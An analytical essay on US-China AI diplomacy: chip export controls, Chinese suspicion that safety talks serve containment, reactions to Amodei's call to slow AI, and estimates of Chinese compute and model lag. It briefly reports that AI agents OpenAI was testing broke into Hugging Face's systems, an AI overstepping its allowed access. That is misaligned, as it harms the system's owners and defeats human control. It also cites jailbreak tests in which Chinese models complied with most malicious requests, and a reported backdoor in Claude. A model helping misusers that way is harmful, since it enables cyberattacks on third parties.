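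Ministries have since made the complaint more sharply. In September 2026 US officials accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's. The commerce ministry replied that the accusation was further proof that Washington was "seeking to monopolize computing power", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. Three days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article on AI for a magazine run by the internet regulator that "certain countries" use entity lists and technology controls in the name of national security to keep others from advanced technology, as translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Both statements are about American technology policy in general, and neither blames the AI talks.

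Scholars draw the connection more directly. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it increasingly treated China's advanced AI as a strategic threat. She also criticized Beijing for calling for substantive technical talks without publishing an agenda for them, which left Americans to propose many of the topics.

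Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants, describes chips as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. This resembles Kydd's idea, because a licence is harder to fake than a friendly speech. The paper reports that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. But besides the revenue share, the terms required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering in China. The paper considers China unlikely to accept approval on such terms as a substitute for fair market access.

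Some Americans do present the controls as part of their approach to the talks. Fudan's account quotes Bessent as saying in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails. On the second day of Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and kept its advantage in compute, and Anthropic thought Americans were most likely to engage China successfully on safety in this scenario. Anthropic was treating the controls as leverage, and a Chinese reader could fairly conclude that some people who favour talks want China to negotiate from a weaker position.

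The chip controls give Chinese officials a reason to doubt the American offer of safety talks, but the evidence does not show that the two policies are contradictory. Washington imposed the first controls more than a year before the two presidents agreed to any AI dialogue, so it could hardly have designed them around one. The Soviet cases also show that a government can restrict a rival's technology and still reach agreements with it on a shared danger. Chinese companies ordered few H200s once Washington allowed the sales, which weakens the idea that chip sales are the best test of the offer.

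### Safety as the next reason for restrictions

In July 2026 Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with a speech on AI governance. He said countries must "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese ministries have made about chip controls since 2022. He did not say that the United States was using AI safety to contain China.

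In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports a warning from the account Yuyuan Tantian that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The account is close to the Chinese government but has no authority to speak for it.

Chinese scholars have made more careful versions of this claim. During Trump's visit to Beijing, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a Fudan centre on AI governance, warned that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international work on AI safety, reported her remark in its newsletter AI Safety in China, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.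 Six months later BIS restricted the renting of compute to Chinese companies, which affected the cloud services Cai had mentioned, although BIS justified the rule more by concerns about weapons and espionage than about accidents. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, had argued in April that American talk of safety was "increasingly fused with national security considerations". She feared that security narratives would become "tools of exclusion".

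An American order in June 2026 is the best evidence that this fear is reasonable. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and had taken it offline by Friday, after BIS sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which can require a licence for a particular export without a public rule. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the apparent trigger was a call in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration about jailbreaks, or ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. McGuire said on the podcast that the letter restricted access from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States.

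CEPA, a Washington research institute, reports that the White House acted because Anthropic's related model Mythos 5 made hacking easier. Officials lifted the restrictions as abruptly as they had imposed them. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that export law had covered software and technical data for decades, but officials had designed it for separate transfers from one party to another. They had now extended it to a service that anyone could use over the internet at any time.

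The order shows that Washington can impose an export control over a worry about misuse within days and without publishing its reasons. It is poor evidence that the worry was a pretext for holding back China. The order applied to every foreign user, including those in allied countries, and restricted an American company's newest product. Anthropic did not officially sell its models in China, so Chinese companies lost less than European ones. CEPA complained that the United States had made itself look like an unreliable partner.

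Chinese companies have another reason to worry, even if the talks deal only with criminals and terrorists. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. This is hardest with open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies once people have downloaded them, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, now derive from Chinese ones, according to the consultancy Trivium China. Even a sincere and neutrally worded rule against spreading powerful models could therefore affect Chinese companies more than their American competitors.

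Chinese writers also point out that open models can help with defence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In her September article, Xiao wrote that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them.

But both sides often treat AI as a security threat. Xiao cites American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and proposals for security reviews of Chinese models. Xiao also cites a Chinese government database that reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. In July, Trivium China described reported talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on Chinese models, partly because of security risks. If Beijing restricts its own open models for such reasons, it will find it harder to dismiss the same reasons as a cover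 for containment when Americans give them.

Several American advocates of dialogue also ask for very little that could hold China back. Thorbecke wants each government to know what the other fears and how it is responding. She rejects any package deal that trades chip access for safety promises. She cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, who argues that without this knowledge each side will assume the other is neglecting safety to win a race. Their proposal would not limit training or open models. It does ask China to reveal information, however, and former officials quoted by Chow recommended that part as a source of intelligence.

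### Slowing down and the American lead

The loudest Chinese reaction followed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) argued that AI capabilities were improving too quickly for risk prevention to keep up, and listed loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. His plan had three stages. Companies would first admit independent evaluators, then companies in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually governments, including China's, would coordinate internationally.

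In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips, to act against chip smuggling and to stop unauthorised distillation. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which is close to Sullivan's wording in 2022. Global Times quoted his prediction that these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

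Two days later, a China Daily editorial called the proposal "self-serving". It argued that American restrictions were moving from hardware to software because the chip controls had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's proposal, and the editorial compared the three to a club that wrote its rules before announcing the guest list. It said they wanted to "blunt China's AI advance", obtain favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* reports that a Global Times editorial accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance,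 and said that doing so would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

In a briefer response, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. He did not repeat the newspapers' theory about the executives' motives.

Arithmetic shows why Amodei asked for both things and why Chinese readers objected. Suppose American companies lead by eight months, McGuire's estimate, and both countries advance at the same pace. If the Americans worked at half speed for a year while the Chinese kept their pace, the Americans would make six months of progress at the old pace and the Chinese twelve, so the lead would shrink to two months. If controls also cut the Chinese to half speed, the lead would stay at eight months, and if they cut the Chinese to a quarter, it would grow to eleven. American companies could then slow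 down and keep their lead, because China would have slowed at least as much without having agreed to it.

On this point the Chinese critics read the essay correctly. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and its restraint. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the American critic Bauschard also found a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI might escape human control and his wish for the United States to dominate it. Amodei could answer that the order of the stages matters. A country that slows down alone gives its rival an opening, and Amodei does not expect China to slow down voluntarily at first. But if the Chinese government accepted this order, it would join a global arrangement several years later, when it expected to be further behind and to have less influence over the terms.

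The critics' other accusations are weaker. China Daily objected to a safety framework that excluded China, although Amodei's last stage includes it. The essay was also a private citizen's proposal, and the US government rejected its main recommendation. On 14 September Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins". He agreed with Amodei about staying ahead of China, but did not give safety as the reason. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to American legislation and voluntary steps by Amodei's own company, so the restraint he was asking for still began in the United States.

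The commercial motive is harder to judge. Xiao told Global Times that Anthropic was protecting itself from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that companies raise their valuations by portraying AI as dangerous and decisive. Anthropic stands to gain if Washington stops Chinese companies from distilling its models, so self-interest helps explain that part of the essay. It is a weaker explanation for the parts about slowing Anthropic's own work and admitting outside evaluators, from which the company has less to gain.

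ChinaTalk suggests that many Chinese readers look for a hidden interest because they find the stated belief implausible. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, its writer told a well-informed Chinese attendee that Amodei thinks AI will greatly increase national power and that democracies should therefore lead in it. He asked whether there was really nothing else. The suspicion has also spread to engineers with no part in diplomacy. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that Anthropic's permanent control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. His post drew mostly supportive comments and was still online five days later.

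The table arranges the statements by speaker.

| Speaker | Controls and cooperation | Safety as a reason for restrictions | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Told Biden in 2023 that controls hold China back | Opposed "overstretching" national security, without naming the talks | No known public comment |
| Ministries | Accused Washington of monopolising compute | Condemned controls "in the name" of national security | Condemned "fearmongering" |
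| State media | Said chip curbs had failed and were moving to software | Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could serve containment | Called Amodei's plan "self-serving" and a "Cold War playbook" |
| Scholars and commentators | Xiao described a contradiction; the Fudan writers called chips a test | Cai and Xiao warned against treating all AI as a security matter | Accused Anthropic of commercial motives |

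In the table, Xi and the ministries object to American technology policy, and only the state-media account ties containment to the safety talks. The China Daily editorial that attacked Amodei also called for "practical engagement" through the planned dialogue.

### What China does at home

Chinese officials could believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust American motives. They could also exaggerate their distrust to get better terms. Their conduct at home gives some evidence on both points.

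On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, China published an updated AI safety framework, drafted by an official standards body under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology might escape human control. Amodei had also cited recursive self-improvement in his essay. An official Chinese document thus treated loss of control as a serious possibility on the same day that the American president dismissed such warnings as exaggerated.

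This concern did not begin with Amodei or with American invitations to talk. In July 2023, four months before the Woodside summit, China's ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum about "reckless competition among countries". MIRI collected these quotations because they were promising, so they show that senior officials raise the danger but not how often it decides policy.

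According to Concordia AI figures cited by Thorbecke, the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. That may partly reflect the growth of AI research in general, and a count of papers does not measure their quality. But Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, although a single set of results was enough to count.

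China's institutions are also better prepared to talk about safety than to test for it. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, and that it did not appear to have the structure to test advanced models independently. Its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned publicly about existential risks from AI. They can speak to foreign experts with authority, but there is no sign that they can require a Chinese company to delay a release.

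Language causes a further difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese policy on AI *anquan* may therefore cover runaway systems, data leaks and politically forbidden content at once. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses this to challenge Westerners who think the two countries' views are converging, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Its main example is a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Chen's September article supports this challenge, since he judged threats from AI above all by what they might do to the Communist Party's political security. The 14 September framework supports the view that the two countries are converging, because it covers recursive self-improvement, which has little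 to do with censorship.

This record makes it unlikely that Beijing regards the danger as an American invention. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She also warns that after a major AI incident Beijing might close itself off, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, instead of sharing what happened. If so, the incident channel could fail for reasons unrelated to the chip controls.

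It is harder to tell whether the accusation of containment is a bargaining position. If Beijing were making it only to get chips, one would expect officials to offer safety commitments in exchange, or to complain less when Washington eased the rules. They have not publicly made such an offer, and the complaints continued after the H200 approvals. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, since a government holding out for a better offer might behave the same way. The anger of engineers such as Liu, who have nothing to bargain for, suggests that many people in China believe the accusation.

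Chinese officials probably do suspect that safety talks serve containment, but the claim can also be useful to Beijing, and they probably choose when to make it. Presenting American safety proposals as an exclusive club strengthens their case for bodies in which China has more influence, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization it launched in Shanghai. In these forums they want support from developing countries, many of which have their own reasons to resent American technology controls.

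### Whether chip controls are "AI safety"

The researcher Zilan Qian argued in an essay, "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", that American researchers have added to the suspicion through the way they talk. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* summarises the essay in a reply. Qian described American AI safety researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that they would support it. She asked why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research. In her view, calling export controls "AI safety" makes Chinese researchers suspicious of safety work unrelated to chips, which damages the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere.

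Silicon Ranch agrees that these researchers behaved foolishly, and traces their mistake to an argument for export controls. Everyone wants to reduce existential risk, the argument goes, and export controls reduce it by limiting the number of actors with powerful AI, so everyone should support them. This leaves out the question of who gets to keep the technology, on which people may disagree strongly even if they agree that fewer actors would be safer.

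The reply nevertheless argues that the controls are a safety measure because they limit who can build dangerous systems. It compares them with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which do not prevent countries from cooperating on reactor safety or nuclear waste. It also argues that controls and engagement can proceed together if different organisations handle them. For example, RAND can work on export controls while Concordia AI or METR, an American group that tests AI models, talks to Chinese developers.

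Whether the controls reduce the danger is a separate question. The reply concedes most of Qian's point about trust, since it advises American researchers not to expect Chinese colleagues to welcome controls as they would other safety work. It also accepts that restricting Chinese frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, and suggests that Washington restrict chip sales but give Chinese companies broad cloud access to compute, monitored for dangerous uses. In November 2026 BIS moved in the opposite direction. The concession rests partly on a judgement that current models are well below a dangerous level, which is harder to defend now that Anthropic has withheld Mythos.

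The reply's definition of safety would worry a Chinese official even more. It argues that AI safety should include preventing human rights abuses by people who use AI, and expresses the hope that the controls will also make it harder to protect authoritarian regimes. Many people outside China share those aims, but a Chinese official who hears "AI safety" used this way would be right to conclude that it includes weakening his government. He might then assume that a proposal about runaway agents has the same aim.

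The suggestion that different organisations can keep the subjects apart may hold for unofficial talks among researchers, but in the official talks the Chinese side meets Bessent on both subjects. Qian's advice could still help there, with almost no downside. American officials could justify chip controls on military grounds and reserve the word "safety" for dangers that both governments want to prevent.

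### The terms Chinese writers propose

Chinese scholars have published fairly detailed terms for cooperation. Cai sets out three principles. First, exchanges should be reciprocal and cover incident reports, model testing methods and deepfake detection. She says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance systems that the United States alone had defined. Second, cooperation should have a limited scope and give priority to dangers such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and the role of AI in nuclear command. Third, it should be open to developing countries, so that a few technological powers do not write the rules for everyone.

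Her first principle has become a common Chinese position. Lim (2026), in the Singaporean commentary *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes the aim as an equal seat where countries set AI standards. American officials have sometimes made that sound unlikely. Fudan's account quotes Bessent saying the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into its approach and then "roll those out to the world".

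Xiao offers the most practical proposals. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), published during Trump's visit, she asked Washington to stop treating every part of AI governance as a matter of containment. Her September article starts with misuse by non-state actors, where she sees the clearest chance of early progress. The governments could identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve special protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A joint technical group could then meet regularly to compare how each side tests models before release. For emergencies, she would begin with named contact points in the relevant agencies and build a more formal channel later. This is close to what the presidents agreed three weeks later.

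She also wants scientists to be able to meet without worrying that taking part will make future travel or exchanges harder. This would require very little of Washington, and it affects the quality of the official talks because most of the expertise in both countries is outside government. Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, proposes extending the Lima statement to nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia, and agreeing on detailed "red lines" because a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic.

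None of these scholars demands an end to the chip controls before cooperation can begin. The Fudan writers, who attach the most importance to chips, expect gradual consultations on specific issues rather than a single comprehensive relaxation. Xiao asks only that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Her request seems to describe what Chinese participants would prefer rather than a condition for talks, since Beijing went ahead with the Shenzhen summit days after BIS limited rented compute.

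## What the controls do to Chinese computing power and to the shared risks

The Chinese scholars who published terms for cooperation did not make easing the chip controls a condition. That may be because the controls hurt China less than the dispute over them suggests, or because Beijing doubts it could rely on American chips even if Washington sold them freely. Neither government publishes a full count of the compute that Chinese companies use, so analysts have estimated it from company accounts, customs records, court documents and press reports.

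### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory or software. Nvidia's H20, for example, has only about 15 per cent of an H200's arithmetic speed, but its fast memory makes it well suited to running trained models.

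In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
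| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had produced worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same number. ChinaTalk is still confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

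Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research organisation that tracks AI development, puts China's share lower, at about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022. It estimates that 72 per cent has ended up in the United States. The two estimates of China's share are closer than they seem, because Epoch AI uses customs and production records, which show where chips are but not who rents them. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world total.

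China's own production of AI chips remains small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. McGuire's figure of about 2 per cent is lower, probably because he compares China with all American companies, not only Nvidia.

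Huawei's main difficulty is getting high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024. Much of Huawei's recent output used foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory.

A domestic supplier can dominate a market while producing little if two governments keep out most of the foreign competition. This limits what can be concluded from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), which seems to point the other way. It forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market this year. Tom's Hardware had earlier put Nvidia's share at just under 60 per cent.

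Lower investment, as well as the controls, helps explain why China has fewer chips. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cites an estimate by the consultancy Rhodium Group that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres last year as Chinese companies did. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The controls may themselves account for some of the spending gap, since Chinese companies cannot buy chips that suppliers are barred from selling them. The ratio of American to Chinese compute therefore does not measure the effect of the controls.

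### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations alleging that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total had gone to China or gone missing. Epoch AI discounted that total because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up on the assumption that police and journalists notice only about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000.

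The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single new case can also change such estimates a lot. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. As a result, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China.

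Trade statistics give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The estimate starts from data centres that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It then adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

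ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on these chips, because of the delay in sending data between countries. Anthropic's policy memo *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. The newspaper's account is more plausible. During training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so the distance to China matters little.

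The November 2026 rule on rented compute therefore aims at what may be China's biggest source. Its limit for a data centre equals about 750 H100s, while ChinaTalk's median estimate for all rented chips is more than a million. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips instead. Either way, Chinese companies stand to lose far more from this rule than they gained from licensed sales in the preceding months.

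### Chips that Washington approved and Beijing kept out

The licensing terms of January 2026 required American tests and a 25 per cent charge, and limited China to half as many H200s as American customers received, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

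China had still not bought any of the chips by late April, according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, which cited what the commerce secretary had told the Senate the week before. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March and then reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's permission, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington.

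The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA and based on unnamed sources.

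An H200 is roughly one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese compute. They amount to more than all the foreign AI chips China had legally bought by April, and about two thirds of what Huawei will make this year.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive gave no reason for ending the shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

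Chinese companies want the chips much more than their government does. CNA's source said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow. This is good evidence that the controls and Beijing's import limits together leave companies short of compute.

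Beijing seems to accept the shortage in order to build its own industry. Lohn told the commission that Beijing's policy was to promote domestic suppliers even if that meant near-term limits, and that it may fear relying on technology that Washington could cut off in a crisis. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to save H200s for training models and to run the models on Chinese chips. They may also have seen an advantage in not looking eager, since rushing to buy every H200 on offer would have shown Washington how much China valued the next concession.

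### How far Chinese models trail American ones

McGuire's estimate that Chinese models are eight months behind matches a measurement by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) benchmarked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Lohn's figure for Chinese models in general was about half a year.

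CAISI and AISI tested the same DeepSeek model and reached different estimates of how far behind it is, so the choice of tasks accounts for much of the difference. A developer can do well at programming and exploits while lagging in science or general knowledge. The gap also depends on the date of the comparison. If a Chinese model is five months behind when it comes out, and no better one appears for four months, the gap grows to nine months. Measuring at each new release therefore gives a smaller gap than measuring halfway between releases.

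CAISI compared only publicly released models, so it left out Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the best systems in each country was therefore probably larger than eight months, unless a Chinese company was also withholding a comparable model.

A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored far below the American models and could not complete the hardest stages of an attack.

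None of these tests isolates the effect of the chip controls. The gap in cyber skills narrowed between 2025 and 2026 even as Washington tightened several rules, but it might have narrowed faster without the tighter rules. Distillation also let Chinese developers copy abilities that would otherwise have required far more compute.

Predictions about tighter controls are even less well supported. McGuire thinks they could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and Anthropic's memo says that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Neither shows a calculation. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, likens the company's position to religious belief and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. The criticism is fair about the forecast but too harsh on one point, because the memo does cite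 Chinese executives who say that a shortage of chips holds them back.

### What the figures mean for a bargain

An offer to ease the controls is valuable to Beijing only if the controls deny it compute that it wants and cannot get another way. The more effective the controls are, the more China would gain from easing them and the more the United States would give up. If China can easily get around them, it already has much of what Washington would be offering.

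The evidence on the H200 indicates that easing controls was worth a great deal to Alibaba and Tencent but much less to the Chinese government, which would have to sign any safety agreement. In the invented bargaining example, easing was worth 6 to China, and China held out for it if it thought the chance that the United States would concede was above one in four. If easing were worth only 1, China would hold out only if it thought that chance was above two in three. Because Beijing cares little about H200s, a safety agreement without chips is easier to reach, but Washington also has less to offer in exchange for a demanding one.

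Other concessions might interest Beijing more, and their value would last for different lengths of time.

| Possible easing | Evidence that it would help China | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| More H200 sales | Companies pay triple last year's price, but Beijing blocks most imports | Loses value quickly as faster chips appear |
| Rented compute abroad | Perhaps a million H100-equivalents in use before the November 2026 rule | Keeps its value if data centres upgrade, but Washington can withdraw it |
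| High-bandwidth memory | Limits how many chips Huawei can make in 2026 | Loses value as Chinese memory production grows |
| Chipmaking equipment | Chinese factories cannot make chips denser than about 5 nanometres until at least 2030 | Lasts longest |

Beijing might value memory and equipment more than the H200, because they would strengthen the domestic industry it is protecting from that chip. Washington would give up the most by allowing their export, since it could never take back the factories they made possible. By contrast, Washington could cut off rented compute if China broke a safety commitment, so Beijing would hesitate to depend on it.

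Even a generous offer of particular chips would soon shrink relative to new production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If all ten approved companies had received 100,000 H200s, those one million chips would equal about 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. If Nvidia's output grows as fast as the market, their share would fall below 2 per cent in 2027 and below 1 per cent in 2028. Safety commitments would have to last much longer than that, so Washington would need to offer something that grows with the technology, such as a share of each year's production.

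Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If Washington intends to bargain away the memory restriction, it therefore has some reason to do so sooner, although a supporter of the controls would answer that the restriction is most useful before 2028.

### Whether fewer chips make AI safer

Supporters claim that the controls also reduce the risks of AI misuse and loss of control. If they are right, relaxing the controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments would make sense only if the commitments were worth more than the protection lost.

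Silicon Ranch's argument about limiting the number of actors is weaker for misuse, where the danger comes from the least protected model capable of harm. AISI's measurements imply that a criminal who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards would wait four to seven months for an open-weight model with similar cyber capabilities. The controls may lengthen that wait, though nobody has measured by how much.

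A longer gap would help cyber defenders. AISI has warned, according to The Decoder, that the shorter gap leaves them less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Lohn explains that AI can write software patches faster than companies can install them, because some systems are hard to shut down and a bad patch can crash a computer. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. A hospital that takes six months to update its machines would get real protection from an eight-month gap but almost none from a four-month gap.

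Anthropic's memo adds evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety tests, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

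Chinese readers might discount CAISI's results because NIST, the US standards agency it is part of, says that CAISI's job includes assessing "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition. But the British institute also took part in the Kimi K3 test, which found that the model helped with attacks without objecting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a similar weakness in GLM-5.2.

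These measurements show that some capable Chinese models are easy to misuse. They don't show that chip controls would fix this, because all the models appeared while the controls were in force. Rules on what developers may publish would address the problem directly, but American export law cannot impose them on a Chinese company, and Beijing would have to agree to them.

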